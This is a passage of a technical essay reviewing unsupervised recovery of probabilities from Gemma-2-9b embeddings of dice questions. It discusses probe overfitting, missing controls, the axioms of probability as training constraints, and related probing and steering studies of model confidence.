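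The regressions explained 68% of the variance in the true probability, with by far the largest weight on the first variable, the recovered probability. The recovered probability explains the same share alone, since its correlation with the true probability is 0.826, which squares to 0.68. The other variables therefore add almost no information about the true probability.

The variables also encode other content, but they do not each correspond to a single feature. The ninth variable predicted half of the variance in the number of rolls. The seventh predicted 61% of the variance in whether the question concerned a sum, and the fifth predicted the same share for the type of comparison. Four variables together predicted 68% of the variance in the outcome. But the regression explained only 6% of the variance in the number of sides, which every answer depends on.

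These figures are consistent with a first variable that tracks only probability, but the variable could also partly track wording. The comparison feature has values for "less than", "equal to" and "greater than", but none for "other than". A variable that was low for "equal to 5" and high for "other than 5" would therefore appear to track the true probability rather than the comparison, because an exact total is nearly always unlikely.

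### Results by layer

Zhu and colleagues trained the VAE on embeddings from nine of Gemma-2-9b's 42 layers, which they numbered from zero. These results are for the training dice.

| Layer | Similarity of paired embeddings | Incoherence | Correlation with judged | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.97 | 0.023 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.021 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 37 | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
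| 33 | 0.83 | 0.038 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 29 | 0.85 | 0.021 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 0.87 | 0.034 | −0.87 | −0.76 |
| 19 | 0.85 | 0.020 | −0.87 | −0.79 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.018 | −0.68 | −0.51 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.014 | −0.45 | −0.47 |

The correlations turn negative from layer 25 down because training does not fix which sign of the variable means "likely". Their size, not their sign, indicates how strongly the variable is related to the odds.

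Here too, coherent probabilities can be inaccurate. Layer 10 gives the most coherent probabilities, with an incoherence of 0.014, but they have the weakest relation to the true odds. Someone who did not know those odds and chose the layer with the lowest incoherence would choose the one least related to them.

At layer 37, the recovered probabilities have a correlation of 0.89 with the truth, well above the neighbouring layers. The two correlations in that row may have been swapped, since at almost every other layer the recovered probabilities follow the written answers more closely than the truth. If the figures are right, layer 37 gives the most accurate recovered probabilities in the study, and working mainly with the final layer made the results much less accurate. Testing layer 37 on the test dice would help show whether the figures are right, but Zhu and colleagues tested only the final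 layer on those dice.

The variable's correlation with the written answers already has a magnitude of 0.87 at layer 19, less than halfway through the network. So the variable, whatever it measures, appears before the last few layers, where the model prepares its next token.

### A linear probe that could fit anything

For comparison with a method that learns from correct answers, Zhu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the log-odds of the true probabilities from the embeddings. The probe was almost perfect on the training dice, with a correlation of 1.0 and a squared error below 0.0001. It failed on the test dice, where its average incoherence of 0.854 means that it typically gave both members of a pair probabilities close to 0 or both close to 1.

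The likely cause is too few training examples. According to the technical report *Gemma 2* (2024), the 9-billion-parameter model has embeddings of 3,584 numbers. The 1,728 events and their complements give 3,456 embeddings, so the probe had 128 more weights than examples. Unless some embeddings are exact combinations of others, a linear regression with more weights than examples can match any set of targets perfectly, including random ones. The probe's success on the training dice therefore doesn't show whether the embeddings encode probability.

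Having slightly fewer examples than weights is also close to the worst case for new questions. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, analyses the smallest set of weights that fits the training data exactly. With n examples, d dimensions, true weights β and noise of variance σ² in the targets, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is approximately:

(1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ² n/(d − n)

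The second term grows without limit as n approaches d. When many sets of weights fit the data, some of them are small, but as n nears d fewer sets fit, and even the smallest may need very large weights to reproduce the noise. These large weights give erratic predictions for new inputs. With n = 3,456 and d = 3,584, the noise is multiplied by 3,456/128 = 27. With half the examples, the factor would be 1,728/1,856, or 0.93.

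The formula assumes independent, normally distributed inputs, and Gemma's embeddings are far from meeting that assumption. Exact dice odds also contain no random noise, although any part of the log-odds that is not a linear function of the embedding has a similar effect. So the factor of 27 is not a prediction of the probe's error. The change to new dice may also have contributed to the failure, but the number of examples alone is enough reason to expect a poor result.

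Zhu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the probabilities directly instead of the log-odds, with the same number of examples and weights. It failed in the same way, and its predictions could fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

The standard remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ‖β‖² to keep the probe's weights small, at the expense of a perfect fit. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) that with the best choice of λ, the peak in the error disappears and more data never increases the error, under assumptions like those of the formula above. They also found a counterexample with less regular data. In practice, researchers choose λ by measuring the error on held-out examples.

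Work on language models routinely uses penalties of this kind. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses ridge regression for probes that predict continuous quantities. *RAPTOR* (2026) chooses the penalty separately for each model, layer and concept because probing usually involves many dimensions and few examples.

A penalty could still be useful with more data. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes an unpenalized probe trained on 8,000 embeddings from Llama-2-7B, about twice as many as each embedding has dimensions. It predicted its target more accurately than a ridge probe, but changing the embeddings along its direction had no effect on the model's output. Changing them along the ridge probe's direction did steer the output.

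The failed probe is therefore no evidence that recovery without labels works better than learning from correct answers. The dice study also lacks a performance ceiling like the one Burns and colleagues got from a probe trained on labels, so its results don't show how much of the remaining error comes from Gemma's embeddings and how much from the VAE.

### Controls the study lacks

A constant answer of 0.5 would have an incoherence of 0, lower than that of any method in the study. Zhu and colleagues do not report its squared error, but their other results limit the range of possible values. Every event appears with its complement, so the true probabilities average 0.5, and the squared error of the constant answer equals their variance, V.

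The recovered probabilities had a squared error of 0.101 on the test dice, clearly better than the best constant answer, which would have scored between 0.16 and 0.20. That answer's error equals V, the variance of the true probabilities, and the other results put bounds on V. Estimates that have correlation r with the truth have a squared error of at least (1 − r²)V. For the written answers, this gives 0.0927 ≥ 0.469V, so V is at most 0.198. The linear probe's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of −0.133 with the truth, so its error is at most 0.25 + V + 0.133√V. Its error was 0.465, so V is at least 0.162.

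A rule that uses only the wording of the questions is a stronger baseline. The four test combinations have 133 possible totals, so an exact total has an average probability of 4/133, or 0.03. Suppose a quarter of the pairs concern an exact total, and the rule assigns 0.03 to "equal to", 0.97 to "other than", and 0.5 to every question with a threshold. Its answers would be perfectly coherent, with a squared error of V − ¼ × 0.47², between 0.11 and 0.14, and a correlation with the truth between 0.53 and 0.58.

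The recovered probabilities do better than this rule, but it comes quite close on squared error without using any numbers from the question. The actual share of such questions may differ from a quarter. Separate results for exact-total and threshold questions would show how much of the 0.733 correlation comes from distinguishing "equal to" from "other than".

The comparison also depends on the temperature, which Zhu and colleagues set to 5 without fitting it to anything. A different value would move the recovered probabilities away from 0.5 or towards it, which would change the incoherence and the squared error but have much less effect on the correlation. Reporting the spread of the recovered probabilities alongside the incoherence would make it harder to mistake estimates that are merely close to 0.5 for coherent ones.

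It is also unclear how much the results depend on chance, because Zhu and colleagues give one figure for each setting and do not report how it varies when training starts from different random weights. Farquhar and colleagues used 50 random seeds and found that the results of contrast-consistent search could depend on the seed. They also included probes with random weights as a lower baseline.

Their tests with distracting features would need a small change for the VAE, because its nine unchanged variables can store a word that both questions share. A harder test would put "Banana" in one question of each pair and "Shed" in the other, assigned at random. Switching between the two questions would then change the word as well as the event, so the first variable could satisfy the training objective by recording the word instead of the odds. A more natural version would add a remark to one question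 that Alice thinks the event is likely, and to the other that she thinks it is unlikely, again at random. If the recovered probabilities still followed the dice, that would be much better evidence that the method finds probabilities in particular.

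## What the complement rule leaves undetermined, and what further axioms would add

A six-sided die has 62 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and they form 31 complementary pairs. The complement rule allows any number from 0 to 1 for one member of each pair, so it leaves 31 numbers free. The full set of axioms leaves only five free, because the probabilities of five faces determine those of the sixth and of every larger event. The rule that Zhu and colleagues imposed therefore leaves most of the distribution undetermined, including which direction means "likely", how far a probability lies from 0.5, and whether the numbers relate to the dice at all.

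### Direction

Reversing the sign of the first variable, z, in both the trained encoder's output and the decoder's input changes neither the rebuilt embeddings nor the predictions for complements. The divergence penalty also stays the same, because it depends on the square of the mean. But every recovered probability p becomes 1 − p, so "a 5" might go from 0.17 to 0.83. The incoherence score does not reveal the reversal, because |(1 − p) + (1 − q) − 1| equals |p + q − 1|, where q is the probability recovered for the complement.

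This is why the correlation with the true probabilities could go from +0.83 at Gemma's last layer to −0.76 at layer 25. Zhu and colleagues note this change of sign but don't explain it. Multiplying z by −1 turns the −0.76 into +0.76, and one obviously likely event is enough to show that the reversal is needed.

The signs may not be independent, though, since five positive layers are followed by four negative ones. If each VAE's sign were an independent coin toss, nine layers would show at most one change of sign only 3.5% of the time (18 of 512 sequences). Perhaps every VAE started from the same random weights, so neighbouring layers, which have similar embeddings, tended to get the same sign.

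### Scale

Converting z into a probability requires a function G. The complement rule asks only that

G(z) + G(−z) = 1

The complement rule forces G(0) to be 0.5 but fixes no other value. The logistic function satisfies it, and so does the cumulative normal curve, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Stretching or compressing either curve horizontally gives further solutions.

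Zhu and colleagues report using a temperature of 5 for the conversion, but their formula for the recovered probability contains no temperature. They do not say whether they divided or multiplied z by 5.

| Conversion | Probability at z = 1 | Probability at z = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, temperature 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Logistic, z divided by 5 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| Logistic, z multiplied by 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
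| Normal curve | 0.841 | 0.159 |

Every row sums to 1, so the complement rule does not determine whether a given encoder output means "barely more likely than not" or "almost certain".

Dividing the encoder's output by 5 follows the usual convention in machine learning, but it fits badly with the rest of the method. To express a probability of 1/6, the encoder would have to output −8.05, which is eight standard deviations from the centre of the prior, and training penalises departures from the prior five times as heavily as usual. If the program multiplies by 5 instead, the encoder only has to output −0.32.

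The reported errors also favour multiplication. If estimates have standard deviation s, correlation r with the truth and the right average, their squared error is

V + s² − 2rs√V

where V is the variance of the true probabilities, which is at least 0.162 for the test dice. With r = 0.733, an error as low as the reported 0.101 requires s to be at least 0.13. Dividing z by 5 flattens the logistic curve to a slope of at most 1/20, so z itself would need a standard deviation of at least 2.6, compared with 1 in the prior. That is possible but unlikely under such a heavy penalty.

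The choice of scale also changes the incoherence score. In the earlier example, an event and its complement had z values of −1.6 and +1.4, which gave an incoherence of 0.030 at temperature 1. Dividing z by 5 lowers the score to 0.010, and multiplying it by 5 lowers the score to 0.0006. Compression brings both probabilities close to 0.5, while stretching brings one close to 0 and the other close to 1. Enough compression lowers the score for any pair of values, but stretching does so only when the two values have opposite signs.

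One can also compress the probabilities themselves by replacing each p with 0.5 + c(p − 0.5), where c is between 0 and 1. This multiplies the incoherence score by c. Gemma's written answers to the test questions had an incoherence of 0.137, so setting c to 0.28 would reduce it to 0.038, the figure for the recovered probabilities. The correlation with the truth would stay at 0.729, practically the same as the 0.733 that recovery achieved. This formula would therefore match the VAE on both measures without using any information about dice or embeddings.

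Only the squared error would distinguish the recovered probabilities from a compressed version of Gemma's written answers. Compressing the answers this much would raise their error from 0.093 to between 0.11 and 0.15, while the recovered probabilities had an error of 0.101. The VAE therefore did something better than compress Gemma's answers, but showing this requires the true probabilities.

### Content

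When c = 0, every answer is 0.5, which satisfies the complement rule perfectly but is uninformative. At the other extreme, the answers are confident but concern something irrelevant, like the arbitrary yes/no features that satisfy the loss in contrast-consistent search.

Suppose we give each of the 62 events on a die a value of either 0 or 1. We can see how much the rules exclude by counting the assignments that remain as we add each rule.

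| Rules imposed | Free numbers | Yes/no assignments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complement rule | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |
| Complement rule and monotonicity | 31, within limits | 2,646 |
| All the axioms | 5 | 6 |
| All the axioms, with equally likely faces | 0 | 0 |

### Monotonicity on a die

Monotonicity fixes which direction of z corresponds to higher probability. Rolling a 5 implies rolling an odd number, so "odd" must be at least as probable as "a 5". If z is −1.6 for "a 5" and 0 for "odd", the rule holds, but reversing the sign of z gives "a 5" the higher value and breaks the rule. One pair of nested events with clearly different values is enough to settle the direction, without knowing any true probabilities.

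Monotonicity, which requires an event to be no more probable than any event it implies, also excludes many orderings. For a die roll, the five events "at most 1" to "at most 5" can be ranked in 120 ways, and only one ranking respects the implications among them. Together with the complement rule, monotonicity limits the probabilities of mutually exclusive events. Rolling a 5 implies not rolling a 6, so P(5) ≤ 1 − P(6), and the two probabilities cannot sum to more than 1.

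Monotonicity also requires two descriptions of the same event to have the same probability, because each implies the other. For example, "greater than 5" and "equal to 6" describe the same event on one six-sided die. A variable that encoded only the type of comparison, with a high value for "greater than" and a low one for "equal to", would violate this requirement, although it could satisfy the complement rule perfectly.

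Monotonicity does not fix the scale, because stretching or compressing z preserves every ranking. It also allows all 62 events to have probability 0.5, since equal probabilities satisfy "at least as probable". It does not rank events that are not nested, such as "a 5" and "a 1 or a 2". Some of the 2,646 surviving assignments are far from any probability distribution. One gives 1 to every event that contains at least two of the faces 1, 2 and 3, and 0 to every other event, so "a 1 or a 2" has probability 1 although "a 1" and "a 2" each have probability 0.

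### Additivity on a die

Additivity excludes that assignment. It also excludes assigning 0.5 to every event, because the probabilities of the six faces would then sum to 3. If the faces are also equally likely, each must have probability 1/6.

This determines the scale. Suppose an encoder outputs the correct log-odds for each face, −1.609, and three researchers convert them in different ways.

| Conversion | Probability of one face | Sum over six faces |
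|---|---|---|
| z divided by 5 | 0.420 | 2.52 |
| z unchanged | 0.167 | 1.00 |
| z multiplied by 5 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

All three obey the complement rule, but only one is additive. Events with two, three, four and five faces must have probabilities of 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, so additivity fixes the curve at several points instead of one. In principle, these points can distinguish the logistic function from the normal curve. The z value for a one-face event must be 2.32 times the value for a two-face event under the logistic function, whatever the temperature, and 2.25 times under the normal curve. This difference is small enough that noise could hide it. The comparison is informative only for an encoder trained without additivity, because training with additivity would adjust z to fit whichever curve the researchers had chosen.

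Equal likelihood of the faces is a fact about fair dice that does not follow from the axioms. The axioms also allow a loaded die, as well as the six yes/no assignments, each of which treats one face as certain to come up. For a single die, additivity and equal likelihood together determine every answer, so a method that imposed both would have the correct answers built into its loss and would no longer recover probabilities without supervision. The more revealing experiment would impose additivity alone and then check whether the six faces receive equal probabilities.

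### The product rule on a die

Zhu and colleagues leave further axioms to future work and give the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) P(B given A), as an example. For a fair die, the probability of an odd number is 1/2 and the probability of a 5 given an odd number is 1/3, so the probability of a 5 is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Answering 0.5 for every probability violates the product rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

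The product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), constrains a model only if researchers ask for the conditional probability in a separate question, such as "The roll was odd. What is the probability that it was a 5?" Otherwise, the rule just defines P(B given A) as P(A and B) divided by P(A).

On its own, the product rule leaves a different ambiguity of scale. If a set of numbers obeys it, so do their squares: 1/4 × 1/9 = 1/36. The complement rule excludes the squares, since 1/36 + 25/36 is not 1. The two rules also yield additivity when the complement rule holds for conditional questions:

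P(A and B) + P(A and ¬B) = P(A) × [P(B given A) + P(¬B given A)] = P(A)

Any two mutually exclusive events can be written as "A and B" and "A and ¬B", where A is the event that either happens. Researchers could therefore obtain additivity by adding conditional questions and their complements to the training set, without asking about every possible union.

The existing architecture would handle this rule less neatly than negation. Negating an event twice restores the original, just as flipping a sign twice does, so negation needs only one operation on one code. A conjunction combines two codes into a third, which does not determine the original two. Their log-odds do not simply add, since 0 for "odd" and −0.693 for "a 5, given odd" must produce −1.609. The decoder would need both codes and a formula, or another network, to combine them.

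### When an ordering determines the probabilities

Because the scale is so hard to fix, it is tempting to trust only the ranking that z gives to events. Decision theorists have long studied how much a ranking reveals. Konek sets out the main results in *Comparative Probabilities*. De Finetti proposed five axioms for the relation "at least as probable as":

- The certain event is strictly more probable than the impossible one.
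- Every event is at least as probable as the impossible one.
- If X is at least as probable as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as probable as Z.
- For any two events, one is at least as probable as the other.
- If Z excludes both X and Y, then X is at least as probable as Y exactly when "X or Z" is at least as probable as "Y or Z".

Any ranking of events by a single number satisfies the third and fourth axioms. The fifth is a version of additivity for rankings, and de Finetti conjectured that every ranking that satisfies all five is produced by some probability distribution.

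In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five outcomes. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, list the four comparisons that cause the trouble. A ranking of this kind can be built by giving outcomes 1 to 5 the weights 14, 12, 10, 7 and 5, and ranking events by their total weight. Four pairs of events then tie:

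| More probable | Less probable | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 2, 4 or 5 | 24 |
| 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 19 |
| 2 or 5 | 3 or 4 | 17 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 | 12 |

If we break every tie in favour of the event on the left, the resulting ranking satisfies all of de Finetti's axioms, but no probabilities can produce it. Outcomes 1 and 3 appear once in each column, and outcomes 2, 4 and 5 appear twice in each. The two columns therefore have the same total whatever the five probabilities are, so the left side cannot be larger in every row. The axioms do not rule out this ranking because the conflict appears only when all four comparisons are added together.

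Konek presents a condition, published by Dana Scott in 1964, that can replace de Finetti's last axiom. It applies to any two lists of events that are certain to contain the same number of true ones, as the two columns do. If each event in the first list is at least as probable as its partner in the second, then each must be exactly as probable as its partner. Making this replacement guarantees that a suitable distribution exists for any finite set of outcomes. Conder and Slinko report that with fewer than five outcomes, every ranking that obeys de Finetti's axioms comes from some distribution. For six outcomes, as on a die, they found that excluding conflicts among four or five distinct comparisons is enough to guarantee a distribution, though some comparisons may need to be counted more than once.

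This failure matters little for embeddings, because the weights above match the disputed ranking except for a tie, and no encoder is precise enough for its ties to be meaningful. A more practical problem is that more than one distribution can fit the same ranking. If three outcomes rank 1, 2, 3 from most to least probable, and "2 or 3" is more probable than 1, then the probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 fit, and so do 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The range is wider if some comparisons are also missing, and Konek describes results that represent such partial rankings by a set of distributions instead of a single one.

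Leonard Savage obtained a unique distribution in 1954 by assuming that the possibilities can be divided into any number of equally likely parts. The training set of Zhu and colleagues includes a 17-sided die, whose faces can serve as 17 such parts. If the encoder ranks "a 5" on a six-sided die between "at most 2" and "at most 3" on the 17-sided die, the probability of a 5 lies between 2/17 and 3/17, or 0.118 and 0.176. This range requires only the two comparisons and the assumption that the 17 faces are equally likely. Dice with more sides would narrow it.

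Cesáreo Villegas replaced Savage's partitions with two conditions. The first, monotone continuity, is that if every event in a growing sequence is at most as probable as some event B, so is the event that the sequence approaches. The second excludes atoms, which are possible events that cannot be divided into less probable possible parts. Each face of a die is an atom, so Villegas's result does not cover a die by itself. *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* (Mackenzie, 2019) proves that atoms are acceptable if some event that contains none is at least as likely as its complement. For example, a coin toss could decide between spinning a continuous dial and rolling a die. All these results rely on a rich supply of events to make the probabilities unique, so a list of 1,728 questions can only narrow their range.

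### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox started instead from "plausibilities", real numbers on an unspecified scale, which is a fair description of z. He assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibilities of A and of B given A, and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. He also required that different ways of calculating the same plausibility agree. For example, "A and B and C" must have the same plausibility whether one combines A with B first or B with C.

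Cox derived from these assumptions that plausibilities can be rescaled into numbers that obey the product rule. As in the die example, any power of these numbers also obeys the rule, and the condition on negation determines which power makes the values for an event and its complement sum to 1. If the theorem applied to an encoder's outputs, it would therefore identify the missing function G.

Cox left some assumptions of his theorem implicit, and his proof requires the functions involved to be smooth. More seriously, the theorem fails for finite sets of events. The requirement that calculations agree then applies only to the few combinations of plausibilities that occur, so some plausibilities satisfy Cox's assumptions but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. Later authors have repaired the theorem by adding assumptions. Critics still dispute whether the plausibility of a conjunction must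 depend on only two numbers.

Researchers could test that last assumption for an encoder by looking for pairs of conjunctions whose parts have the same z values but whose own z values differ. If they found many such pairs, no choice of G would make the recovered numbers obey the product rule. Even a successful rescaling would show only how to read the numbers as probabilities, not whether those probabilities describe a fair die, a loaded die or someone's mistaken opinion.

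### A sketch of a loss with more axioms

The dice questions already contain what a stronger constraint would need. For any number k, a roll is below k, equal to k or above k, so the three probabilities must sum to 1. Rolling exactly k also implies rolling at most k. Writing p for the recovered probability, one could add these terms to the VAE's existing objective, to be made as small as possible:

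λ₁ [p(below k) + p(equal to k) + p(above k) − 1]² + λ₂ max{0, p(equal to k) − p(at most k)}²

This loss is a sketch that no one has published or tested on embeddings of dice questions. The first term imposes three-way additivity. The second imposes monotonicity and is zero unless the more specific event has the higher probability. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each term. The next table gives each term's unweighted value for a six-sided die with k = 3.

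| Recovered probabilities | Below 3, equal to 3, above 3 | Additivity term | Monotonicity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.333, 0.167, 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, with direction reversed | 0.667, 0.833, 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.111 |
| Correct log-odds divided by 5 | 0.465, 0.420, 0.500 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Correct log-odds multiplied by 5 | 0.030, 0.0003, 0.500 | 0.220 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
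| Certain of a 5 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One-third for each | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

Every row can satisfy the complement rule exactly. The new terms penalize a reversed direction, a wrong scale and the constant 0.5, but not the last two rows. Giving each answer one-third would fail once the loss covered several values of k, because "below 3" and "below 4" would have the same probability, which requires "equal to 3" to have probability zero instead of one-third. Certainty about the 5 would still pass, however many values of k the loss covered.

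An explicit penalty for violating additivity would make additivity weaker evidence, just as it would for the complement rule. One way to avoid this is to impose some axioms and hold others back as a test. As a first test, anyone with the existing encoder could check, without new training, whether its probabilities for "below k", "equal to k" and "above k" sum to 1. Zhu and colleagues do not report this check. It would be more informative than the incoherence score because nothing in their method pushes the probabilities from three separate questions towards a sum of 1.

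Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes a single penalty that covers every axiom at once. It is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against a whole set of probabilities, the measure that Andrews and Sarkar applied to stated forecasts:

L(p) = max over bets b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here bᵢ is the stake on event i, and 1ᵢ is 1 if that event happens and 0 if not. By de Finetti's theorem on betting, L is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all the numbers, so no further test of the same numbers could show that they are incoherent. Andrews stresses that the penalty does not select the right distribution and should be used alongside other training signals.

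A standard algorithm computes L quickly when the list of outcomes is short. A die has six outcomes, but 20 unrelated yes/no events have over a million combinations. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of events grows. Checking only the rules that connect a few events at a time is still feasible.

### Attempts to impose several rules

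The closest experiment on embeddings extends contrast-consistent search to questions with more than two possible answers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, had a model write several solutions to each problem. To each solution they added either "This is a true answer." or "This is a false answer.", took the embedding of the last token at a middle layer, and trained a small network to turn it into a probability. They used no labels and imposed three requirements:

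- The probabilities of the "true" and "false" versions of a solution must sum to 1, with the same confidence loss as in contrast-consistent search.
- Solutions that reach the same final answer must have equal probabilities.
- The probabilities of solutions that reach different final answers must sum to 1.

The third requirement is additivity: the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers must sum to one, provided that one of the answers is correct. When Wang and colleagues imposed this using only a squared error, the probabilities drifted towards being equal, as in the last row of the table above, so they added a term that penalizes evenly spread probabilities. This term suits mathematics problems with one right answer, but it would distort the probabilities of chance events, as the confidence loss would.

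They then removed each requirement in turn. The table gives the percentage of grade-school math problems that Mistral-7B answered correctly. "Best solution" chooses the answer from the most probable solution. "Added up" sums the probabilities of all solutions that reach an answer, which favors answers that many solutions reach.

| Requirements imposed | Best solution | Added up |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 50.4 | 53.1 |
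| Without the complement rule | 34.8 | 51.8 |
| Without equality for the same answer | 44.2 | 52.8 |
| Without additivity over answers | 38.1 | 50.0 |

For comparison, a majority vote among the solutions scored 43.8%, and the same network trained on correct labels scored 61.2%. The "best solution" figures are a better test of what the network extracted from the embeddings, because popularity doesn't affect them. Every requirement made a clear difference to those figures.

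Without additivity, the network tended to give 1 to every text ending in "true answer" and 0 to every text ending in "false answer". These outputs satisfy the complement rule perfectly but depend only on the wording, not on the solutions. Additivity penalizes this shortcut, because several competing answers cannot all have probability 1. This is direct evidence that a second axiom can exclude a shortcut that the complement rule allows. However, the evidence concerns picking right answers, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the probabilities themselves were accurate.

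*LogiCoL* (2025) trains a search system's embeddings to respect relations between sets. A query for orchids of Malaysia but not Thailand should not retrieve the same documents as a query for orchids of Thailand, and a narrower query should retrieve a subset of the documents that a broader one retrieves. The second relation resembles monotonicity. But *LogiCoL* changes the embeddings instead of reading a quantity from an existing model, and its scores measure how well documents match a query, not how likely events are.

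Imposing one rule on a model's probabilities does not necessarily make them satisfy the others. Dragonevskiy tested this on the probabilities that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave to affirmative answers, after training it to be consistent across negations and question formats. The training did not include rules connecting three statements. For conjunctions, it did not help: the average profit available to a bettor was 0.069 after training and 0.070 in the original model. For chains such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C", a later version of the training reduced the profit from 0.0036 to 0.0015. This mixed result is a reason to test each axiom separately on recovered probabilities too.

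## Other evidence of probabilities inside language models

Other researchers have looked for probabilities in embeddings without imposing axioms. They usually train a probe on known outcomes or on the model's own outputs, then check whether the embeddings contain information that the written answer lacks.

### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

Most of these probes estimate the chance that the model's own answer is correct, which can differ greatly from the probability of the event. Suppose someone asks a model whether the next roll of a fair die will be a 5, and it answers "No". The event has a probability of 1/6, but the answer has a 5/6 chance of being correct. If they instead ask for the probability of a 5 and the model answers "one in six", the answer is certainly correct, although the event still has a probability of only 1/6.

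The complement rule applies to the probabilities of events, not to a model's confidence in its answers. Asked whether a fair die will land on 5, a model should answer "No", with a 5/6 chance of being correct. Asked whether it will land on anything other than 5, the model should answer "Yes", also with a 5/6 chance of being correct. These two confidences are coherent even though they sum to 1.67. They have to be converted to event probabilities before the rule can be applied. "No" with confidence 5/6 gives the 5 a probability of 1/6, and "Yes" with confidence 5/6 gives the other faces a combined probability of 5/6.

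In open-ended forecasting, the probability that the model's answer is correct equals the probability of the event it predicts, because a prediction that a candidate will win is correct exactly when that candidate wins. A probe for correctness therefore estimates the probability of the event the model predicted, but it gives no probabilities for the rival candidates.

### Probes on forecasting models

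*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events from retrieved articles. For each question, the model outputs its reasoning, a short answer and a probability that the answer is right. These probabilities averaged about 50%, but only about 37% of the answers were right. The researchers trained probes on the model's internal vectors to predict whether an answer would be correct.

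To measure calibration, they grouped the forecasts by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's mean confidence and its share of correct answers. The average gap was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the best probe. Answers with a stated probability of 0.93, for example, were right only 70% of the time.

The probe was no better than the stated probabilities at telling correct forecasts from incorrect ones. Given one of each, it ranked the correct one higher 75.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the stated probabilities. Its advantage therefore lay in the scale of its probabilities. A lookup table that replaced 0.93 with 0.70, and corrected other values in the same way, might do as well without access to the embeddings. In a separate experiment on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues applied such a correction to a model trained to state calibrated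 confidence. The corrected confidence values had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

Results from another model, GLM-4.5-Air, are better evidence that embeddings contain information beyond the stated probabilities. The probe ranked the correct forecast higher 78.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the stated probabilities. The advantage remained after the researchers excluded runs in which the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. For the related GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe was much better calibrated than the stated probabilities, but after similar exclusions its advantage in ranking was small enough to be due to chance.

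*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found a similar advantage in five open-weight models on questions with known answers. Before the models answered factual questions, probes had a calibration error 0.18 lower than stated confidence and ranked 11 percentage points better. On mathematics, the gains were only 0.01 and 5 points. The probes were usually best calibrated in the middle layers and often worse in the last ones, whereas Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with the final layer.

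They also read the embedding before the model reasoned. This may matter little for forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter version of their forecaster an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer at once. On 67% of the test questions, its immediate answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning. Its confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. In the smaller model, a probe at the end of the prompt ranked forecasts about as well as one placed late in the reasoning.

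Gemma's dice answers, by contrast, improved when it could reason and was shown both events together. Dice totals require calculation, while the forecaster mostly selects an answer from the articles it is given, which may explain the difference. The smaller version of the forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles contained the answer, and on about 30% when they did not.

### Does the model use the signal?

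A probe can find information that doesn't affect what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the internal vectors of Google's Gemma 3 27B and observed the effect on its choices.

They first gave the model factual questions with four options and measured its confidence in two ways. Calibrated confidence is the probability the model assigned to the token for its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. For stated confidence, the model saw its own answer in a new run and picked one of ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

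Linear probes on the vector at the last token before the answer explained 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. The 58% is less surprising, because the remaining layers turn this same vector into the token probabilities. The 39% is more informative, because the model states its confidence in a later run. Calibrated confidence does not account for this result, since it explained 27 percentage points less of the variance in stated confidence than the probe did.

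The same vectors predicted poorly whether the answer was right. They ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one only 59% of the time, compared with 62% for calibrated confidence. So they contained a lot of information about how confident the model would appear, but no sign of better information about whether its answer was right. Similarly, in the dice results, the recovered probabilities share many of the errors in Gemma's written answers.

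For the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues added a fifth option that let the model decline to answer. They chose 25 questions on which the model's best answer was far more probable than declining and 25 on which the margin was small. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups did not differ in accuracy. They then subtracted the second group's average vector from the first group's to get a "high-confidence" direction.

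| Change to the vectors | Questions declined | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
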